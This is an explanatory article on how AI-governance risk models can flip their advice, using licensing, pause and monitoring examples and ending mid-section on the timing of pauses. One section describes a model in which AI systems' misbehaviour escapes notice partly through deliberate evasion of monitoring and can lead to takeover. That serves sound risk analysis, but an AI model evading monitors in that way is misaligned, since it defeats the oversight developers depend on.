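# Sign uncertainty and fragile recommendations in quantitative AI governance models

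## What does it mean for a model's advice to change sign?

A quantitative governance model compares the future with and without some policy or research choice about artificial intelligence (AI). The choice may be a licensing law, a pause in training new systems or a budget for safety research. The outcome compared is usually the probability of a catastrophe, which researchers mostly take to mean human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Risk analysts, economists and forecasters have built such models for at least a decade. Some consist of a few lines of arithmetic, while others simulate an AI company month by month.

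One short model appears in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for American regulation from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In its worked example, going at full speed from AI that automates all coding to AI that outdoes the top human experts carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 percent. The net effect of a policy is the probability of catastrophe with the policy minus the probability without it, so here it is about 40 − 75 = −35 percentage points. A policy helps if its net effect is negative and does harm if it is positive.

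An error of ten points in either number would not reverse that advice. Other policies have a net effect that is much closer to zero or depends on a quantity nobody has measured, so a modest correction to the inputs can turn a helpful policy into a harmful one. A fragile recommendation is advice that reverses under changes well within the plausible range. It results from sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether the net effect is positive or negative.

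### A licensing rule as an influence diagram

Decision analysts have drawn comparisons of this sort as influence diagrams since the 1970s. An influence diagram starts with a Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain quantities, called chance nodes, in which arrows show what depends on what. Each chance node has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The analyst then adds decision nodes, for things a person can choose, and a payoff node, for the value of the outcome. Barrett and Baum (2016) drew an AI disaster this way in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. One of their decision nodes is a system of review boards with the power to stop risky projects, and its arrows run to the chance nodes for each way of building a self-improving AI.

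A smaller, invented example is enough for most purposes. A government is considering a licensing rule for developers of the most capable AI systems. Without the rule, the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent. The rule makes licensed developers more careful, which lowers the risk to 8 percent if development stays with them. But with probability q, the rule moves development to a less careful actor, perhaps abroad, and the risk is 15 percent. The diagram has one decision node (adopt the rule or not), two chance nodes (whether development moves and whether a catastrophe follows), and a payoff of −1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise.

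| Licensing rule | Does development move? | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No (probability 1 − q) | 8% |
| Yes | Yes (probability q) | 15% |

To evaluate the diagram, the analyst sets the decision node to each of its values and averages over the chance nodes. With the rule, the risk in percent is 8(1 − q) + 15q = 8 + 7q. Without it, the risk is 10 percent, so the net effect of the rule is −2 + 7q points. The government should adopt the rule at q = 0.1, where the risk with it is 8.7 percent, but should not at q = 0.5, where the risk is 11.5 percent. The switching value of q, at which the net effect is zero and the advice reverses, lies between the two.

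The figures are made up, but the worry about displacement is real. Barrett and Baum point out that a review board in one country may have no say over research in another and could miss secret projects. The AI company Anthropic makes a related argument in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety plans. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, which is a reason to want an independent estimate of q.

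To work out a policy's net effect from an influence diagram, the arrows must stand for causes, which they don't in every such diagram. Suppose countries adopt licensing mainly when their AI companies are already reckless. Countries with licensing would then show more danger than countries without it, and a graph built on that correlation would wrongly show licensing as the cause. *Agent Incentives* (2021), a paper on the formal analysis of influence diagrams, therefore uses *causal* influence diagrams. These are graphs with arrows and no loops, in which the arrows follow the causal structure of the environment. Each node is a decision, a utility (a payoff, which no arrow leaves) or something else. An arrow into a decision node shows what the decider knows beforehand. The licensing diagram has no such arrow, because the government must choose before it learns whether developers will leave.

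The payoff in the example also leaves out the rule's costs and AI's benefits. Someone who counts those could reasonably reject a rule with a negative net effect.

### From monthly danger to a probability

Regulators may prefer to cap danger by the month. The AI Futures Project, for instance, suggests a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. To compare such a limit with a total probability, modellers use the hazard, which is the chance per month of catastrophe, given that it has not yet happened. Summing the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is

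P = 1 − e^(−H).

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI regulation, gives a simple example. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and so a probability of catastrophe of P = 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already happened.

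P rises whenever H rises, so within any single future an analyst can use either one to find the sign of an effect. The size of the effect does depend on the choice, because the same cut in H lowers P much less when catastrophe is already close to certain. An analyst who doesn't know which of two futures will occur should average their probabilities, not their hazards. In the licensing example at q = 0.28, the average probability is 9.96 percent and the rule helps. Averaging the cumulative hazards and then converting the result to a probability gives 10.02 percent, which makes the rule appear harmful. This small difference reverses the advice because the rule's effect is close to zero.

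### Level, size and sign

Much of the argument about AI risk is over how high it is. Gan lists the AI Futures Project's 75 percent alongside Samotsvety Forecasting's estimate of 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an interactive model based on a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, reports a median of 9.15 percent among expert reviewers. It adds that two experts may answer the same question with 15 and 80 percent, a gap that would be unusual between two meteorologists forecasting rain.

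None of this necessarily affects a policy's sign. Doubling every risk in the licensing table, to 20, 16 and 30 percent, makes the net effect −4 + 14q, which is twice as large but has the same sign as before at every q. Conversely, someone could know for certain that the risk without the rule is 10 percent and still know nothing about q, on which the sign depends.

The size of an effect can also be uncertain when its sign is not. If q lies between 0 and 0.2, the licensing rule lowers the risk by between 0.6 and 2 points. The largest reduction is more than three times the smallest, but every value in the range favours the rule. If q lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the rule could do anything from lowering the risk by 1.3 points to raising it by 1.5, so the government can't tell from the range alone whether to adopt it.

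Gan's simulations also show that a policy's effect can keep its sign while its size and the baseline risk change. They use a much fuller model, in which an AI company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan simulates a 12-month pause at the outset under two sets of hazards, assuming that safety research achieves nothing. The pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points when the hazards imply a 75 percent chance without it, and by 0.5 points when they imply a 99.6 percent chance.

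Gan then fixes the risk without regulation at 75 percent and varies how safety research works, in ten versions. A rule that reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research lowers the risk in all ten, though by anything from 15 to 71 points. A cap on the monthly hazard lowers it by 74 points in one version and raises it by 24 in another, because where safety research is weak the company must go so slowly that a low hazard has many more months in which to add up. Two officials could agree on the 75 percent to the last decimal and still disagree about whether to have the cap. (Gan offers these magnitudes as the consequences of one group's judgments, and not as estimates.)

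A government that misjudges the size of an effect spends too much or too little on safety, but if it misjudges the sign, its spending raises the risk.

### Numbers and pathways

Uncertainty about q is parameter uncertainty, because the analyst has settled on a graph but doesn't know one of the numbers in it. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about the graph itself, particularly about which pathways (causal chains from the policy to the outcome) exist. An analyst who never thought of relocation would leave it out of the licensing diagram and find a net effect of −2 points. Testing the 10 and the 8, however carefully, would not reveal the missing pathway.

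A model's graph can represent some of the uncertainty about its structure. Barrett and Baum's model includes a fault tree, a diagram that joins failures with AND and OR gates. They wanted to include safety measures that designers build into an AI before it begins to improve itself, and measures that people take while it is improving. They considered it an open question whether either set is enough or safety requires both, so they drew a gate labeled "AND/OR?" and proposed giving each reading a probability. The choice of gate can change the result a lot even when the parameters stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that each set of measures fails with probability 0.2, independently of the other. The probability of disaster is 4 percent if both must fail and 36 percent if one failure is enough.

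That technique covers only the alternatives that someone has listed. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* uses estimates from reviewers whom the foundation Open Philanthropy had asked for a probability for each of Carlsmith's six steps. A few answers are blank because the reviewers were reluctant to accept the division into those steps. A distribution fitted to the remaining answers captures how much people disagree about the probabilities, but leaves out the views of those who wanted a different graph.

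### Why the sign is hard to settle

Medical researchers use trials to learn the sign of a treatment's effect, meaning whether it raises or lowers risk. To distinguish a 10 percent risk from an 8 percent risk at the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 3,200 patients in each arm. AI policies can't be tested this way because nobody can repeat the development of advanced AI 6,400 times. The AI Futures Project adds that evaluation after the fact is no use when a single failure is irreversible, so any assessment has to look forward. Analysts could use intermediate quantities instead, but measurements of those are also scarce. Gan notes, for example, that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard.

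Modellers therefore rely on judgments, often borrowed from one another. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of international restraint in AI development, takes its 75 and 40 percent from the AI Futures Project's worked example, as Gan does, and describes its numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of catastrophe risk. This is a good way to study a mechanism, but when two such models agree on a sign, the agreement may come partly from shared inputs.

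A second difficulty is that many effects depend on how rivals react. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence in response to the other. Depending on how heavily each weighs the harm from a catastrophe, both may pause, both may race, or the frontrunner may pause while the laggard races to close the gap. A pause by the leader has very different consequences if the rival also pauses than if the rival overtakes it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by roughly four to eight months, and guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, since much Chinese progress draws on American models and algorithms. It thinks China might also halt.

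Informed people disagree about such reactions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, answered a day later for the AI Futures Project that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China before negotiating a joint slowdown. The disagreement isn't only about risk, since Amodei also has AI's benefits in mind. But a good part of it is about how a rival government would respond to an American pause, which we can't estimate through technical work on AI systems.

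Large effects can also work in opposite directions and nearly cancel. Barrett and Baum observe that if people build a self-improving AI earlier, its progress may be slower and easier to contain because hardware is slower, but its designers will have had less time to make it safe. A review board that delays the project therefore raises the risk in one way and lowers it in another. Barrett and Baum don't quantify either effect, so it remains unclear whether delay raises or lowers the risk overall.

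Quantifying a policy's effects is of limited help in determining whether it raises or lowers risk, because subtracting one estimate from another of similar size magnifies the relative error. Under the licensing rule at q = 0.25, greater care among licensed developers lowers the risk by 2 points and relocation raises it by 1.75, for a net effect of −0.25 points. Even if the analyst knew each of those two terms to within 10 percent, which is far better than anyone in this field can manage, the net effect could lie anywhere between about −0.6 and +0.1 points.

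## How can an analyst find where the advice reverses?

In the licensing example, the net effect is −2 + 7q points, where q is the probability that development moves. It is zero at q* = 2/7, or about 0.29. The rule helps below this switching value and does harm above it. To choose, an official only needs to know which side of 0.29 q is on, and may be able to judge that without a precise estimate of q.

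Larger models rarely have a formula this short, but an analyst can often find a switching value with two runs. As Chan and Darwiche (2011) explain in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, a complete scenario in a Bayesian network assigns a value to every node, and its probability is the product of the matching table entries. An entry such as q appears at most once in each product, either as q or as 1 − q. The expected payoff of a decision is the sum of these products, each multiplied by its scenario's payoff. So if the decision is fixed and the analyst has entered no observations, the expected payoff is a straight line in q. The net effect is the difference between two such lines, so it is also a straight line and crosses zero at most once, unless it is zero everywhere.

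The analyst therefore needs to calculate the net effect only at q = 0 and q = 1. For the licensing rule, these values are −2 and +5 points, and the line between them crosses zero at q = 2/7. If both had the same sign, no value of q could reverse the advice.

Medical researchers worked out much of this method. Van der Gaag and Coupé (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis for threshold decision making with Bayesian belief networks*, compute how far a probability can vary without changing the recommended decision. In an example from Coupé (2000), *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision-Theoretic Networks*, a doctor orders a brain scan if the chance of a tumour is between 4.5 and 56 percent, withholds treatment if it is lower and treats at once if it is higher. The chance of a tumour is 0.04 + 0.8x, where x is the probability of a brain tumour in a patient without metastatic cancer. The estimate of x is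 0.05, so the chance is 8 percent and the doctor orders the scan. That advice holds for any x between about 0.006 and 0.65, which is from an eighth of the estimate to thirteen times it.

### After an observation

The straight line becomes a curve once the analyst enters evidence. Suppose that a leading developer threatens to leave if the rule passes. Developers that would really leave make such threats 80 percent of the time, and developers that would stay make them 20 percent of the time. If q is the government's estimate before the threat, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

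0.8q / (0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)) = 4q / (1 + 3q),

and the net effect becomes

−2 + 28q / (1 + 3q) = (22q − 2) / (1 + 3q).

This is zero at q = 1/11, or about 0.09. A government that estimates q at 0.2 should adopt the rule before the threat and reject it afterwards.

The numerator and the denominator are both linear in q, and Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2013) prove in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* that this always happens. A probability given some evidence is the probability of the outcome and the evidence together, divided by the probability of the evidence. Each of those is a straight line in any single table entry x, so the result has the form (αx + β)/(γx + δ). (If a node has more than two values, the proof assumes that its other probabilities shrink or grow in proportion as x changes.)

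Coupé shows that if nobody has yet observed a consequence of the decision, the expected payoffs of all the options are ratios with the same denominator. The denominator cancels when the analyst sets two of them equal, so each pair of options has at most one switching value. Coupé defines the minimum deviation as the distance from the current estimate to the nearest switching value. It can be small even in a large diagram. One of Coupé's examples, a diagram for choosing a treatment for cancer of the oesophagus, contains 217 probabilities. For one hypothetical patient of 92, the best option is no treatment, but it becomes a stent if one of those probabilities is above about 0.18 instead of the estimated 0.1.

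Curves of this form can be very steep where the parameter is small. Near q = 0, the threat makes the licensing rule's net effect four times as sensitive to q as it was before. Chan and Darwiche give a more surprising example, in a network about a fire alarm. When someone reports that people are leaving the building but there is no smoke, the probability that somebody has tampered with the alarm is 50 percent. Changing the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 is enough to raise that to 65 percent. Models of catastrophe contain many probabilities of this size, which people estimate by judgment and could easily get wrong by a factor of two.

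Chan and Darwiche also prove a limit on how far such an error can change the network's probabilities. They measure changes in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If a parameter belongs to a node with two values, changing it can't shift the log-odds of any probability in the network by more than it shifts the parameter's own log-odds. Changing the parameter from 0.02 to 0.036 shifts its log-odds by 0.62, so the probability of a fire, originally 0.029, must stay between 0.016 and 0.053. It falls to 0.021. Log-odds are also a better guide to the size of a test than percentage points. For example, a change from 0.1 to 0.15 is more than twice as large in log-odds as one from 0.4 to 0.45.

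The limit does little to rule out a reversal, because it applies to the risk under each policy and not to the difference between them. When q goes from 0.28 to 0.29, the risk with the licensing rule rises from 9.96 to 10.03 percent. This is a tiny shift in log-odds, but the advice reverses.

Experiments that seem to show Bayesian networks tolerate inaccurate parameters are less reassuring than they look. Pradhan and colleagues reported in 1996 that medical networks were insensitive to errors in their parameters. Kjærulff and van der Gaag object that the experiments averaged the probability of the true diagnosis over many situations, which hides the variation that errors cause. Chan and Darwiche add that we should expect robustness where the diagnosis is already 90 percent certain, because a probability so close to 1 changes little in absolute terms. That reasoning doesn't apply to a net effect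 near zero, where even a small absolute change can reverse the sign.

### Parameters that appear more than once

A model that runs month by month usually uses the same number in every month. The argument for a straight line then fails, because the number can appear several times in one product. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks*, Charitos and van der Gaag (2012) show that the output is a polynomial in that number, or a ratio of polynomials once there is evidence, and that its order grows with the number of time steps. The curve can rise and then fall, so there may be several switching values.

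It takes only two repetitions. In a variant of the licensing example, there are two developers and each leaves independently with probability x. The risk is 8 percent if both stay. If one leaves, the two race each other under different rules and the risk is 15 percent. If both leave for the same country, which regulates them loosely, it is 9 percent. The net effect compared with a risk of 10 percent without the rule is

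8(1 − x)² + 30x(1 − x) + 9x² − 10 = −2 + 14x − 13x².

The rule does harm if x is between about 0.17 and 0.91, and helps otherwise. An analyst who checked only x = 0.1 and x = 1 would find that the rule helps at both and might never look in between. When a parameter appears more than once, computing the net effect across its whole range is safer.

### Varying two inputs, then many

The risk under the displaced actor, 15 percent in the original example, is as much a guess as q is. If it is r percent, the net effect is −2 + (r − 8)q and the switching value is

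q* = 2 / (r − 8).

The rule becomes harmful when the probability of relocation exceeds 0.50 if r is 12, 0.29 if r is 15 and 0.09 if r is 30. If r is 10 or less, the risk after relocation is no higher than it would be without the rule, so relocation can't make the rule harmful, however likely it is.

A two-way threshold plot shows this relation with q on one axis and r on the other. The curve divides the plot into a region where the rule helps and one where it does harm. If two officials' estimates fall on the same side of the curve, they can agree on the rule without settling either number. Coupé draws similar plots with contour lines for the expected payoff. Where the lines are unevenly spaced, changing both inputs has an effect beyond the sum of the separate changes.

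Plots of this kind become hard to read with more than two inputs. *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, by van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues, gives this and the amount of computation required as reasons why sensitivity analysis of these networks usually stops at one or two parameters. Analysts with more inputs often use a tornado diagram instead. They move each input from a low to a high value while holding the others at their central estimates, draw a bar for the resulting range of the output, and put the widest bar at the top.

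The choice of output matters a lot here. The table below uses central estimates of q = 0.1 and r = 15. It also adds an input for how dangerous advanced AI is in general, which multiplies all three risks in the example by the same factor.

| Input | Range tested | Risk with the rule | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General level of danger | half to double | 4.4% to 17.4% | −0.7 to −2.6 |
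| Probability of relocation, q | 0 to 0.5 | 8.0% to 11.5% | −2.0 to +1.5 |
| Risk under the displaced actor, r | 12% to 30% | 8.4% to 10.2% | −1.6 to +0.2 |

An analyst interested in the sign should first check which bars cross zero in a tornado diagram of the net effect, and only then compare their widths. The bars for q and r both cross zero, although r has the narrowest bar in diagrams of both the risk and the net effect. The bar for the general level of danger never reaches zero in the net-effect diagram, but it would be by far the widest in the risk diagram, and an agency using that diagram might reasonably spend its research budget on it.

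One-at-a-time tests can also miss a reversal that requires two changes. Nielsen and Jensen (2003), in *Sensitivity analysis in influence diagrams*, treat the sensitivity of a solution to one parameter and its robustness to joint variation as separate questions. Suppose the central estimates are q = 0.2 and r = 15, for a net effect of −0.6 points. The rule still helps if only q rises to 0.28 (−0.04) or only r rises to 17 (−0.2), but it does harm if both rise (+0.52). An input that has little effect when varied alone may still contribute to a reversal. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives an example of such small effects in a network of two medical tests and a disease, where the probability of disease barely changes when either test's parameter varies alone.

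### Comparing policies draw by draw

Analysts can vary all the uncertain inputs at once with Monte Carlo runs, in which they draw a random value for each input, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times. If q is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, the average net effect of the licensing rule is −0.25 points, but the rule does harm in the 43 percent of draws where q is above 2/7.

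Both results depend heavily on the distribution. If the upper limit for q is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the rule does harm in only 5 percent of draws. If it is above 4/7, or about 0.57, the average itself becomes positive. The upper limit thus has a switching value of its own, which an analyst can report in the same way. (Some methods of choosing a policy do without agreed probabilities altogether.)

The analyst has to run the model with and without the policy on the same random inputs and take the difference within each draw. Otherwise, differences between draws can be mistaken for effects of the policy. Suppose q is known to be zero, so the rule certainly helps, but the general level of danger is log-uniformly distributed between half and double the central estimate. The rule then lowers the risk by a fifth in every shared draw. If the analyst instead uses separate draws for the two policies,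 the risk is higher with the rule in 35 percent of pairs, because the level of danger happened to be higher in the draw used for the rule.

Published distributions of AI risk usually cover only one policy scenario. In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a curve fitted to the reviewers' answers implies that about 10 percent of experts put the chance of catastrophe above 17 percent, and about 5 percent put it above 27 percent. This helps an analyst judge how serious the problem is. To learn whether a policy helps, the analyst would have to ask each reviewer for a second set of answers that assumes the policy is in place, then compare the two sets person by person. Comparing only the fitted curves wouldn't be enough, because reviewers differ from one another far more than most policies would change their answers.

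### Correlated inputs

Monte Carlo runs also require an assumption about how the inputs vary together. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, and r is equally likely to be 12 or 18. If q and r are independent, the average net effect is −0.25 points. But perhaps the countries with the weakest rules attract the most developers, so that a high q comes with a high r. If q and r are always high or low together, the average is +0.2 points and the advice reverses. Each input has the same range in both cases, so tests that vary one input at a time cannot detect the difference.

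Correlation can also cause false alarms. An analyst might raise the risk under licensed developers from 8 to 10 percent while holding the risk without the rule at 10 percent, and conclude that the rule is useless at best. But most reasons to think 8 percent is too low, such as evidence that AI systems are harder to control than expected, are also reasons to raise the other figure. A better method is to write the licensed risk as a fraction of the risk without the rule, 0.8 in this case, and vary the fraction.

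### Which uncertainty matters to the choice?

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. To find the first-order index of an input X for an output Y, the analyst fixes X, averages Y over all the other inputs, and measures how much that average varies as X changes:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y).

An index of 0.6 means that X on its own accounts for 60 percent of the variance. Some variance may come only from combinations of inputs, so a second measure, the total index, adds to each input's own share the variance from every combination that includes it. The standard form of the method requires independent inputs, so correlation is a problem here too.

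Sobol indices improve on a tornado diagram because they cover the whole range of every input at once, but an analyst can just as easily apply them to the wrong output. If q is again uniform from 0 to 0.5 and the general level of danger varies from half to double as before, the general level accounts for about 93 percent of the variance in the risk with the rule, and q for about 6 percent. For the net effect, q alone accounts for 86 percent of the variance, the general level for less than 1 percent, and their interaction for the remaining 13 percent. If the output is just whether the rule helps or harms, q accounts for all of the variance. The general level is therefore irrelevant to the choice, even though it drives nearly all the uncertainty about the risk.

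The value of information measures more directly how relevant an input is to the choice. It is how much the expected outcome would improve if the decision-maker could learn the input before choosing. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012) computes it for influence diagrams, along with the range over which the current best option stays best. With the general level of danger at its central value, the licensing rule lowers the expected risk by 0.25 points. If the government could first learn q, it would drop the rule whenever q was above 2/7, and the expected reduction would be 0.57 points. Learning q is therefore worth 0.32 points, more than the rule itself. Learning the general level of danger would be worth nothing, because no value it could take would change the decision.

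### A forecast that reverses

A 2026 model of AI governability by EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, is a good test of these methods because small changes to its inputs reverse its forecast. The model divides the work that AI systems do in building later AI systems into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one. Uncooperative work is work that mature audits would flag in hindsight as misbehaviour and that tends to pass the same behaviour on to the next generation.

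Each pool's share moves towards its share of new production. Uncooperative work either "leaks" from cooperative work, when well-behaved systems or people accidentally build something that misbehaves, or comes from the uncooperative pool reproducing itself. Developers counter this by detecting misbehaviour and fixing it. The fraction they have detected is m/(m + e), where m is their accumulated monitoring tools and e is the accumulated ways in which misbehaviour escapes notice. Some of e comes from deliberate evasion, and some arises because larger and more automated systems are harder to watch. Misbehaviour stops contributing to the uncooperative pool only when developers have both detected and fixed it.

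EleutherAI starts from an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5 percent, based on OpenAI's monitoring of its own models and Google DeepMind's audits. It assumes developers detect half of all misbehaviour, which makes the true rate 5 percent. With central values for everything else, the uncooperative share of AI labour rises and settles at about 25 percent. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high risk, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary.

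Any one of several changes would bring the share below the threshold. The table lists each change with the range EleutherAI sampled for that input in its Monte Carlo runs.

| Input | Central value | Value that keeps the share under 10% | Range in the Monte Carlo runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI work | 0.062 | below about 0.03 | 0.006 to 0.95 |
| Self-propagation of uncooperative work, relative to cooperative | 1 | below 0.7 | 0.85 to 1.35 |
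| Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 | below 0.7 | 0.73 to 5.48 |
| Rate of fixing known misbehaviour | 1.27 | about six times higher | not varied |

Tripling investment in monitoring would have the same result as the lower evasion advantage. Faster fixing has sharply diminishing returns. Even at extreme rates, the uncooperative share stays at about 8 percent because developers can't fix what they haven't detected. A rate of fixing below the central value, however, is enough to change the forecast to a complete takeover by the uncooperative pool. Some inputs have no switching value. For example, the initial uncooperative share doesn't affect where the share eventually settles.

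When EleutherAI draws seven inputs at random, 35 percent of the resulting futures stay under the line. That share depends a good deal on how much weight EleutherAI gave to low leakage, a number it calls very uncertain. The range for leakage extends well below its switching value, and about 37 percent of draws from the stated distribution fall there. The ranges for self-propagation and evasion both stop just short of the values that would bring the central forecast under the line, and the rate of fixing doesn't vary, so the 35 percent doesn't measure how often each change in the table comes true. The result also depends on where the line is set. By EleutherAI's figures, 12 percent of the high-risk futures never reach an uncooperative share of 20 percent, so a line at 20 percent would raise the proportion of safe futures to about 43 percent.

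The inputs also depend on each other. EleutherAI calculates leakage by assuming that today's 5 percent share reflects a balance between leakage and fixing. If developers already fix problems faster than the central estimate, more misbehaviour must be leaking in to keep the share at 5 percent. Discovering that fixing is faster than assumed is therefore less encouraging than deciding to speed it up from now on, but a test that changes only the rate of fixing gives the same result for both.

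All these reversals are changes in the forecast, from above the line to below it. None of the interventions EleutherAI reports changes sign. More monitoring and faster fixing lower the uncooperative share wherever they have an effect. This is largely due to the model's structure. Fixing never falls on cooperative work by mistake, so heavy-handed correction can't do damage. And when EleutherAI simulates more monitoring effort, it lowers the relative advantage of evasion by the same factor, so the extra monitoring doesn't provoke extra evasion. EleutherAI concludes that developers should invest about three times as much in safety. Any of several uncertain inputs could change that multiple, but not the direction of the advice, because the model has no pathway through which these interventions raise the uncooperative share.

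## When would slowing or pausing AI development raise the risk?

Delaying AI development can do harm in a way that EleutherAI's model can't represent. While a company waits to build a stronger system, its existing systems keep running, and each month adds to the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe. The wait also gives researchers time to make later systems safer. A pause lowers the risk only if their research reduces it by more than the extra months of exposure add. Gan's model of an AI company is detailed enough to compare these two effects month by month.

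### How Gan's model works

Gan models the period from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The company's computing power, K, doubles every six months throughout. Half of it goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers.

Capability, F, is an index that runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. It grows at the rate

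dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK),

where x is the share of computing power in capability research. Because of the square root, four times the computing power only doubles the speed. The factor φ(F) represents the help that AI systems give in building their successors, and it rises tenfold over the period. Progress is therefore slow for a year and then very fast, and the company covers the upper half of the index in roughly the last three months.

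Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard of every later system by e^(−S). When the company devotes the usual 5 percent of its computing power to safety, S grows by 0.0861 a month, so a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, since people learn by studying the systems already in use, and that the other half has diminishing returns to computing power. Devoting all the company's computing power to safety would therefore make learning only 2.74 times as fast.

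The danger has two sources, which Nick Bostrom distinguished in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard, h(F), accrues for every month that a system of capability F is in the world, because it has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard, k(F), accrues for every unit of capability gained, because nobody yet knows the properties of a newly trained system. The hazard per month is

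[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Gan makes state and step hazard equal at every date when development runs at full speed. Together they come to 0.0047 a month when the period begins and 1.20 when it ends, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

If S stays at zero, a company that takes twice as long over every stage faces twice the state hazard but the same step hazard, because it gains the same capability in the end. So in this model, slowing down lowers the risk only if researchers learn something in the extra time or the company spends less time at the most dangerous levels.

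### Where the 75 and 40 percent come from

Gan fits the model to two figures from the AI Futures Project, 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under regulation. Both are judgments that the project gave "for the sake of example", and it called itself "highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

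A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard H of ln 4, or 1.386, and 40 percent corresponds to 0.511. Gan models the regulation, a cap on each company's assessed risk, as a 12-month pause at the start, during which computing power also stops growing. Gan then sets the learning rate to 0.0861 so that this pause lowers H from 1.386 to 0.511.

The model isn't evidence that an early pause helps, because Gan built that result into it. It is more useful for working out how the value of a pause changes with its date and the strength of safety research.

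### The value of a month

Imagine that the company pauses briefly and afterwards develops exactly as it would have done, only later. Call the cumulative hazard still ahead A, the hazard per month of standing still w, and the knowledge gained per month m. A month's pause adds about w to the cumulative hazard. It also cuts everything ahead by a fraction of about m, which saves mA. The net saving is

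v = mA − w.

At the start of the period this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117.

The later months of a pause have less effect than the earlier ones, because knowledge gained early on has already lowered both the danger of waiting and the danger ahead. Gan shows that a pause of δ months changes H by exactly −v × (1 − e^(−mδ))/m. For a 12-month pause, the factor multiplying v is 7.48. With v = 0.117, H falls by 7.48 × 0.117 = 0.875, from 1.386 to the 0.511 that Gan fitted. The factor is always positive, so a pause of any length raises H if v is negative and lowers it if v is positive.

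The switching value of m is w/A = 0.00235/1.386 ≈ 0.0017, about a fiftieth of the fitted rate. Someone who thought the AI Futures Project had overrated safety research tenfold would still favour the pause. The advice to pause is very robust by the tests for fragility.

This changes with later starting dates. The table applies Gan's formulas to those dates, and its last column gives the learning rate at which the pause would stop helping, as a share of the fitted rate.

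| Month the pause starts | Hazard ahead, A | Hazard of standing still, w | Value of a month, v | Switching value of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | +0.117 | 2% |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.005 | +0.111 | 4% |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | +0.088 | 17% |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | +0.039 | 57% |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 321% |

The value of a one-month pause reaches zero at month 15.9. By month 17, the hazard ahead has halved because the company has already passed much of the danger, while the hazard of pausing is almost 80 times its starting level. To justify a pause at that point, the company would have to learn at 3.2 times the usual rate, but it could reach only 2.74 times even if it put all its computing power into safety research.

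The reversal shifts by a few weeks depending on how the company uses its computing power during the pause. If it moves the capability researchers' share to safety research, a pause helps until month 16.7. If it gives everything to customers, learning continues at half the usual speed and a pause helps only until month 14.8.

The reversal date also depends on the judgment behind the 40 percent. If the AI Futures Project had thought that regulation would lower the risk only to 70 percent, the same fitting procedure would give a learning rate about a sixth as large. An early pause would still help, but the reversal would come just before month 12.

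A government would have trouble acting on any of these dates, because it would have to know, for example, that it was in the sixteenth month of an eighteen-month period. Gan cites forecasts for the length of this period with medians from 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. An official could be quite sure how productive safety research is and still not know whether a pause next spring would come early enough to help.

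### Is late time worth more?

The AI Futures Project would rather slow AI development later than earlier. It objects to fixed limits on research computing power partly because most of the delay they cause comes at low capability levels. It thinks an extra month is more valuable later, when more capable AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves and going too fast is more dangerous.

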